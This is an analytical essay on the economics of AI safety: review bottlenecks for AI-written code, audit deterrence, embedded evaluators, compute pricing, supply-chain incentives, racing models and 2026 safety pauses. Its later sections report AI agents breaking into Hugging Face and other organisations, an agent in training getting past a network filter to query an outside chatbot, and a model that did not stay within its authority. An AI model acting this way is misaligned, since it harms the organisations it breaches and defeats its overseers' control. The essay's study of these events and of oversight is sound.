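Software development is one of the few areas with records of who checked what. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

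Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

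People were still reviewing more code than before. If 89% of pull requests had a human review in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 had none. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. About 211 of those 310 had a human review, and about 99 had none, nine times as many as the original 11.

He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found no sudden one, but their measures are indirect:

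- **Merges.** The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. This says little about quality if reviewers have become more lenient or software approves the change.
- **Reverts.** A revert undoes an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is some evidence against a surge in bad code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were also about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this measures whether the AI was undoing someone's work, not whether someone later undid the AI's.
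- **Fixes.** In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same collection of code. The data do not show whether the fix concerned the same files. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues cannot tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

The three measures do not capture incidents, unexploited security holes, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The study therefore supports the idea that AI output can outgrow human review, as in the model, but does not show how much harm results. The study covers one company, which gave its engineers unlimited AI tools.

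Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this difference disappears when the paper weights results by contributor. The rate was below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, whose work showed stronger evidence of automation. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation cannot explain the whole difference.

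*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that people closed most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Reviewing AI code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

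### Checking the company

A regulator that wants companies to install safeguards has to make skipping them a bad bet. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare gains with expected penalties. If q is the probability that a violator is caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation, the penalty deters a company that cares only about average profit when

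qF > G

Suppose a company gains $50 million by omitting required safeguards. If the penalty is $1 billion, the probability of detection must be above 5% to make the omission unprofitable on average. If the penalty is $200 million, the probability must be above 25%. A penalty below $50 million is not enough even if detection is certain. Legal limits on penalties therefore make detection more important.

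G is the extra profit from violating a rule rather than complying with it. For AI safeguards, this is the safety tax the company avoids. If unsafe deployment earns $600 million before penalties, safe deployment is more profitable when the chance of detection is above 5%, but unsafe deployment loses money only when that chance is above 60%.

Cheaper checking can raise q without extra public spending. Suppose a regulator has $10 million a year to audit 100 deployments, each audit costs $1 million, and an audit has a 40% chance of finding a violation if there is one. The regulator can audit ten deployments, so a violator's chance of being caught is 10% × 40% = 4%, and violating is profitable. If audits fall to $500,000 each, the regulator can audit 20 deployments, the chance rises to 8%, and violating is no longer profitable. This assumes that companies cannot predict which deployments the regulator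 will audit, and that every violation it finds leads to the full penalty.

### Embedded evaluators and audits

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. In the example, having evaluators permanently at every company would raise the share of deployments audited from 10% to 100%. If they still found 40% of violations, and each finding led to the full penalty, q would be 40%.

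Evaluators with access may still miss problems, since tests often fail to predict how a system behaves in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Embedded evaluators may be better at finding skipped procedures, which leave records, than at predicting what a model will do.

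Evaluators also need complete records and the freedom to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how two AI safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

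The same article reports, citing unnamed people, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

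Employees can help evaluators find problems if they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak (quoted earlier on monitorability), believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

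Even a perfect evaluator won't deter unsafe deployment if its findings don't lead to penalties. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and does not specify how reviews should work. For now, the penalty would have to come from customers, investors, courts or regulators acting on what evaluators publish. If only one finding in ten led to the $1 billion penalty in the example, a company that skipped the safeguards would face a 4% chance of the penalty instead of 40%, and skipping them would be profitable again.

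Who pays for the checking affects both its quality and the safety tax. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, although an open letter from evaluators says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which avoids this conflict but limits how much they can do. The cost is small for a leading developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and evaluation would be only part of that. For Anthropic, $200 million a year is about 0.3% of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

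A law could require audits, guarantee auditors access to records and punish companies that withhold them. It could also make every developer pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire the auditors, so that no company chooses or pays its own. This fee would not add to the safety tax, because careful and careless developers would pay the same amount. Voluntary audits do add to the tax, since a company can avoid the expense by refusing them.

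### When cheaper checking leads to more accidents

A company that can check AI work cheaply will use AI for more tasks. Suppose a company gives an AI 1,000 tasks a year, and 0.5% of them, or five, end in an accident. Better and cheaper checks cut the rate to 0.1%, and the company now finds it worthwhile to give the AI 10,000 tasks. Accidents double to ten a year because the number of tasks grew tenfold while the accident rate fell only fivefold. Total accidents rise whenever the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the accident rate falls.

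He and colleagues found the same pattern on a small scale, although the cause was cheaper writing of code rather than cheaper checking. They estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, there were 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as without AI, and 1.4 times as many reverts. The number of reverts rose even though they became a smaller share of the work.

The core model of Catalini and colleagues leaves this effect out because it treats verified work as safe and makes the volume of AI work depend on computing, not on the cost of checking. They also propose a rule that would let companies deploy more AI as they verify more of it, as long as total misdirected output stays under a fixed limit. If the unverified share fell from 20% to 10%, a company at the limit could double its volume, and harm would stay the same rather than fall.

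The larger volume is worthwhile if the value of each additional task, after the costs of doing and checking it, exceeds its expected harm. If an accident does $1 million of harm and 0.1% of tasks cause one, the expected harm is $1,000 per task. If the 9,000 extra tasks are worth $3,000 each after those costs, they produce $27 million in value and cause nine accidents, which do $9 million of harm. The extra tasks leave society $18 million better off, even though the total number of accidents has doubled.

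If the extra tasks are worth only $700 each, they bring in $6.3 million but cause $9 million of harm. The company and society together would be better off if the company kept the cheap checks and stayed at 1,000 tasks, with one accident a year. But a company that pays for a tenth of the harm counts only $100 of harm per task, so it will expand anyway.

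## Does a higher price of compute make AI safer?

When compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) becomes more expensive, AI developers can afford less performance but also less safety work. Whether AI then becomes safer depends on how much harder it is to keep a more capable system safe, which nobody has measured. The effect of a price rise is also limited because the largest developers have already signed long-term contracts for much of the compute they will use over the next few years.

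### A race between developers

The single firm in the first example had already built its system. Jensen and colleagues instead model several developers that compete to build a new system and choose how much compute to buy. Each pays a price r per unit and divides its compute between safety (Xₛ) and performance (Xₚ), with these results:

- performance: p = B·Xₚ^β
- safety: s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β give the returns to more compute. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling the compute used for performance raises performance by 41%. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety for the same safety spending, while at θ = 0 performance has no effect on safety. θ can be negative, for instance where buyers want only products that are both safe and capable, as with self-driving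 cars.

The developers compete for a single prize worth 1, and each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The safety level s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, which makes the probability s/(1 + s). At s = 19, it is 95%. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the probability that nobody does, σ, is the product of the individual probabilities. With two developers at 95%, σ is about 90%. A developer's expected payoff is

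σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

where d is what a disaster costs that developer. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone loses d. Each developer spends on safety to protect its own prize and avoid its own loss, and ignores what a disaster would cost the others. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When a higher price helps

Putting the first production function into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

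s = (A/B^θ) · Xₛ^α · Xₚ^(−θβ)

If developers multiply both kinds of compute by a factor k, safety changes by a factor of k^(α − θβ). A higher price leads them to buy less, so k is below 1, and safety rises only if the exponent is negative. **A higher compute price therefore raises safety only when θ is greater than α/β.** Jensen and colleagues state the opposite condition in their introduction, but their formal claim and its derivation support this one.

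With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If developers halve both inputs, safety rises by about 41% when θ = 2 (a factor of 0.5^(−0.5)) and falls by about 16% when θ = 0.5 (a factor of 0.5^0.25).

Developers can also respond to a higher price by changing how they divide their compute. The table shows what happens when the price doubles from 1 to 2 for two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, B = 1, d = 1, and A set so that each starts at s = 19. It first shows the result if both developers halve both inputs, then the equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own spending.

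| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety odds before the price rise | 19 | 19 |
| Safety odds if both inputs halve | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| Safety odds in the new equilibrium | 21.5 | 16.9 |
| Fall in safety compute in equilibrium | 55% | 45% |
| Fall in performance compute in equilibrium | 41% | 52% |
| Chance of a disaster in equilibrium | from 9.8% to 8.7% | from 9.8% to 10.9% |

At θ = 2, the drop in performance makes the systems safer, so extra safety compute does less to prevent a disaster, and developers cut their safety compute by more than half. This cut cancels about two thirds of the safety improvement. The sizes of these effects depend on the invented numbers, but the example shows that a large price rise can have a small effect on risk.

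Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model algebraically. They computed equilibria for a range of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tried, so their claims could fail at values they didn't test. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, but a high price could drive some of them out of the race, which would leave fewer companies able to cause a disaster and less pressure on those that remain.

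### How much harder does performance make safety?

If safety and performance respond equally to compute, raising the price of compute makes AI safer only if, with safety spending unchanged, doubling a system's performance more than halves its odds of avoiding a disaster. Nobody can observe those odds directly. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. This suggests safety training can keep pace with performance in ordinary conversation, but the study doesn't measure the risk of a disaster from far more capable systems.

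More recent evidence is mixed. Filters for weapons questions have become much cheaper even as models have become more capable, but OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. θ may also change over time. If the safety tax peaks and then falls, as Cotton-Barratt expects, expensive compute could reduce risk while the tax is rising and increase risk once it starts to fall.

Some safety research may need time more than compute, which would strengthen the case for a higher compute price. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer's progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In the model, the speed of capability research depends on the amount of compute it receives, while the monthly growth of safety knowledge depends only on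 safety's share of compute. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute.

In Gan's calibration, halving the compute for capability research extends the period from 18 to 22.1 months. A price rise that halved the developer's total compute without changing how it was divided would cause the same delay. The extra 4.1 months of safety learning would lower the danger at the final level of capability by about 30%. However, the developer would also spend longer operating dangerous systems before reaching that level, and if it learned nothing from safety research, the delay would only increase the risk. Gan assumes these returns to safety research rather than estimating them, so the model shows how more expensive compute could make AI safer but is not evidence that θ is high.

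### Giving one developer cheaper compute

A government or cloud company could also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, provided that the developers would lose something if it happened. The favoured developer can buy so much compute that its rivals have almost no chance of winning, so it can spend heavily on safety instead of putting everything into performance.

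A small discount can have the opposite effect. Unless θ is fairly low, the favoured developer uses the cheaper compute to build a more capable system that is harder to keep safe. Its rivals still have a chance of winning, so they may cut their safety spending to keep up.

The result for large discounts depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wants advanced AI as soon as possible, regardless of competition, may keep spending on performance after its rivals have fallen behind. A large discount would also create a near-monopoly, and the model does not include the resulting costs to customers.

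With smaller discounts, the effect on safety depends on which developer receives them. Jensen and colleagues test a 50% discount in a race where one developer is twice as productive as the other. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the less productive developer is safer, because helping the leader makes the other cut corners on safety. At higher values of θ, favouring the leader is better because the leader then faces less pressure, although at the highest values they show, giving no discount is safest.

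Giving cheaper compute to the more cautious developer is not always safer either. Suppose one developer correctly judges how difficult safety is and its rival underestimates it. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is badly mistaken, the cautious developer should get the discount. But if the rival is only somewhat overconfident, giving it the discount can be safer, because a cautious developer that falls behind gives up less safety to catch up than an overconfident one would.

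### Cheaper capability and rising spending

The price in the model is for a unit of compute, but customers pay for finished work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Anthropic attributes both reductions to a mix of lower prices and greater efficiency.

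Such figures are easy to dispute because the cost of a completed task depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, each completed task costs $2.50. A model that costs $1.50 per attempt but succeeds half the time costs $3 per completed task. Adding the time people spend finding failures could change the ranking again.

Total spending on compute has risen even as each task has become cheaper. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. It spent about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of the spending in the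 first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers.

The price a developer pays for compute also depends on when it buys. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, the company says this was the main reason its second-quarter operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

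In the model, cheaper chips and better training methods affect safety differently. Cheaper chips lower r for both safety and performance, so they make AI safer if θ is below α/β. A training method that improves only performance raises B. If B doubles and the developer buys the same amount of compute, safety is multiplied by 2^(−θ), so it falls at any θ above zero. At θ = 0.5, it falls by 29%, and safety methods (A) would have to become 41% more productive to offset this. The newer classifiers are an example of an improvement in A.

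A compute tax would have to rise quickly to offset such progress. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by 40% a year, restoring the original cost would take a tax of 67% after one year and 178% after two.

### Paying for chips that nobody uses

Developers buy much of their compute years in advance. Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they cover different contracts at different dates. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives Reuters' account of a confidential draft of the company's stock-market filing. The later figures come from the public filing (the S-1) and its amendments. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* describes one of those amendments.

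| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by the end of June 2026, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, from the confidential draft | CNA |
| $782–807 billion | The outlet's own sum of the deals named in the October S-1, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
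| $895.4 billion | Committed spending on compute and infrastructure, from an early November amendment | Boston 25 News |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and some lasting until 2045, from the 10 November amendment | Observer |

The last total is the most recent and comes from the company itself. About $452 billion of it is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. That one-year amount is slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year if its revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion.

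Most of Anthropic's large compute contracts are hard to leave. Under its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. The contract with Google has similar terms. The most flexible large contract, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period alone would cost more than $9 billion.

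These terms help suppliers borrow the money to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that a long lease gives lenders a predictable stream of payments, and the chips and buildings serve as collateral. A clause that let a developer stop paying during a safety pause would make that income less certain, so lenders would probably charge more.

The contracts make pausing more expensive because a firm that stops still has to pay for its compute. In the example with revenue of 100 and running costs of 40, switching the system off for a year leaves a firm 60 worse off if it can cancel its compute and 100 worse off if it can't. Suppose the system turns out to be dangerous, no safeguards are ready, and the firm expects to pay 80 for accidents if it keeps the system running. It would then lose 20 by continuing. If it can cancel its compute, it loses nothing by stopping, so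 it switches the system off. If it can't cancel, it loses 40 by stopping, so it keeps the system running.

The extra cost falls if the developer can use the compute for something else. Anthropic runs its chips as a shared pool, and its S-1 describes customer demand as exceeding supply. If Anthropic paused training, it could use some of the chips to serve more customers or do safety research. It could also hold back a new model and keep selling the old one. But Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers and free users accounted for only about $3 billion of the $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have to roughly triple that service to use all the remaining capacity.

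Anthropic could afford idle chips for some time. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before its stock-market listing. Together these would cover almost two years of payments at the coming year's rate. A pause of a few months would therefore be very expensive but would not by itself bankrupt the company.

A pause may also delay progress by less than its length, because new chips keep arriving. In Gan's calibration, installed compute doubles every six months, so a developer that stopped capability research for half a year would resume with twice as much compute. It could continue safety research during the pause, but afterwards it would make up part of the lost capability progress faster than it could have made that progress during the pause.

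### Taxing compute

A compute tax raises the price of compute for every developer it covers. A 10% tax would have cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly 6% of its revenue. In the one-firm example, the same tax raises the safety tax from 4 to 4.2 and the share of harm at which safety becomes profitable from 0.27 to 0.28. The compute tax raises money but slightly weakens the incentive to install safeguards, unless it also slows the race and θ is high enough for that to help.

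Existing contracts would further weaken the effect of a higher compute price. A developer that had agreed to buy a minimum amount of compute would pay a purchase tax on that amount whether or not it used it, so the tax would give it no reason to use less until it negotiated new contracts. A tax on each hour of use would take effect immediately, but the government would need to know how much each data centre was running.

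Developers could avoid a tax on rented cloud capacity by using their own chips. Anthropic is already moving towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips. Developers could also avoid a national tax by training abroad, and foreign rivals would never pay it. In the model, a tax that reaches only some developers works like a discount for the others. A modest difference in price can increase risk, for instance by making the taxed developers cut safety to keep up.

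A few companies could collect much of the tax. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have yet to fulfil. Collecting the tax only through large cloud providers would leave out developers that use smaller or foreign suppliers, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

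A tax on performance compute alone would improve safety under much weaker conditions. If developers halved that compute and left safety compute unchanged, safety would rise at any θ above zero. With α and β at 0.5, it would rise by 19% at θ = 0.5 and double at θ = 2. But the same chips can do both kinds of work. A developer could describe an experiment that mainly improves performance as safety research, and an auditor might struggle to prove otherwise if both kinds of work shared a pool of chips.

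A discount for passing a safety audit avoids the need to sort compute by purpose. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the model, Jensen concludes that simply changing prices does not look especially promising and that conditional discounts are probably much better. In the one-firm example, a 10% discount on all compute would make safe deployment more profitable even for a firm that pays for none of the harm. The firm would pay 37.8 instead of 42 for compute and earn 60.2, compared with 60 for unsafe deployment. But if the audit misses half of the firms that skip the safeguards, those firms get half of the discount on average. Unsafe deployment then earns an average of 62, and the firm drops the safeguards again.

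Companies already attach conditions to compute financing. Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, released in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. This condition rewards Anthropic for expanding, but an investor or government could make similar payments depend on audits.

### Charging more for risky uses

An AI company could also charge users more for requests that its classifiers consider risky. This could make it expensive to keep trying different jailbreaks until one works. If each attempt costs 2 cents, 200 attempts cost $4. If the price instead rises by 5% after every flagged attempt, the same 200 cost about $6,900.

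An attacker could avoid almost all of this charge by opening more accounts. Ten attempts from each of 20 accounts would cost about $5. To prevent this, the company would have to verify users' identities or detect accounts that are used together, which also requires it to keep data across sessions. Users of downloaded models could avoid the charge entirely, and a well-funded attacker could pay it.

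An honest biologist with 200 flagged questions would face the same $6,900 bill. The company could give approved laboratories a free allowance, but it would then rely on its vetting rather than the price. The company would also earn money from risky requests, so it might prefer to charge for a request that it should refuse. Paying the surcharge into a public fund would remove that incentive.

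## Do competition and customers reward safer AI?

Competition rewards AI companies for preventing errors that hurt their own customers, but does much less to protect anyone else. A race to build a powerful system first can make every developer in it less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their revenue kept growing, although the incidents may still have cost them money.

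### Safety in the AI supply chain

Tsoy models an AI supply chain in which one upstream provider supplies a language model to several downstream firms, which use it in competing services. The analysis covers routine errors that become rarer with more safety training, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

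The companies act in four steps:

1. The provider chooses how many examples, n, to collect for safety training.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how many further examples, k, to collect for its own service.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells, including the cost of accidents, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

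Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra accident cost when nobody adds safety training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but mostly a transfer within the industry, so firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms, β equal to 1 and moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise industry profit. This is still about 3% less than would maximise the sum of profits and customers' gains from trade. With closer substitutes (0.8), each firm aims for about 9% more than would maximise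 that sum. Neither benchmark includes the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

More competitors can also reduce safety. In a crowded market each firm sells less, so it gains less from lowering its accident cost per sale. With the same moderately close substitutes, going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's safety target by a third. The provider may make up for this, because its own investment benefits all ten firms.

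In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing for accidents. It invests in safety because a safer AI model saves the firms money, so the provider can charge a higher fee. But the firms keep part of the saving when they bargain over the fee. If the provider captures half of the saving and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter as many examples as would maximise industry profit. The firms would all gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each firm negotiates separately.

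As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, they make up for what the provider leaves out. Their services end up just as safe, but the industry spends more than necessary. The provider's underinvestment reduces safety only when the firms rely on the provider for all of the training. Tsoy also finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms.

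These incentives depend on how much of the harm the firms bear through penalties or a damaged reputation. If they bore only 5% of it, b would be a twentieth of its full value. With β at 1, the level of safety they aim for would then fall by about 78%.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment in safety, although a very strict one can drive companies out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to downstream firms.

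In their simplest example, a provider raises safety from zero to x at a cost of x², and one downstream firm then raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². Revenue equals y, because customers pay more for a safer product. If the companies have agreed to split revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product's safety ends up at 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the firm's product to reach 0.49. This is below the current level, so it looks harmless. But the provider can now stop investing, because the firm has to reach 0.49 by itself if it wants to sell anything. The firm still makes a tiny profit, so it complies. The table compares this rule with a stronger one that applies to both companies:

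| | No rule | Firm must reach 0.49 | Provider must reach 0.5 and firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's contribution to safety | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Firm's contribution to safety | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Firm's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so a weak rule could reduce safety by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by leaving all the work to the firm.

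The stronger rule doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Each company benefits from the other's spending on safety, but neither can count on it. If they only promised each other to do more, the firm would gain by cutting back after the provider had spent its share. A binding rule prevents this, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

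Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences seem to matter most. First, Tsoy's firms aim for a certain level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a standard below that level has no effect. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firm adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the provider has done and covers a shortfall only if a rule requires it, so the rule gives the provider a reason to leave one. Second, the companies in Laufer and colleagues' model agree how to split revenue before the provider invests, so the provider keeps its share even if it does no safety work. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing and gets less for a less safe model.

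Which assumptions fit better depends on the risk. A travel agency can test and train a chatbot on its own bookings, so it can make up for gaps in the provider's work. But the agency can do little about a model's ability to help design a pathogen, so a rule against that risk would have to apply to the provider.

### Rivalry in a race

In both supply-chain models, safety earns or saves the companies money. The argument that competition reduces safety goes back to a model without customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models N teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

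A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/N, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/N on average. The two effects balance at

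s = μ/(eN)

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ = 2, using the paper's formulas for three levels of information:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

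Enmity raises the risk, and so do additional teams in these examples. Information can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. But more teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

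When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is less careful in a closer race. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

The model has only one prize, while actual AI companies can share a market. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a year, so a company can come second and still have a large business. This should make companies less willing to take risks than the teams in the model, unless they expect that whoever first builds a much more powerful system will take most of the market.

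### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages the risks of its most advanced models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. With this change, Anthropic resembles the leader in the racing model, which takes precautions only as far as its lead allows, so its pledge gives the least protection when the race is close.

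Both companies then had serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The companies announced the August pauses themselves, OpenAI in *Path to Astra* and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour.

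| Company | What it held back | Timing | Reason or preceding event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its models' breaches of three organisations |
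| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Announced by 25 September, until it is confident in additional safeguards | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved by 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests |

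The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

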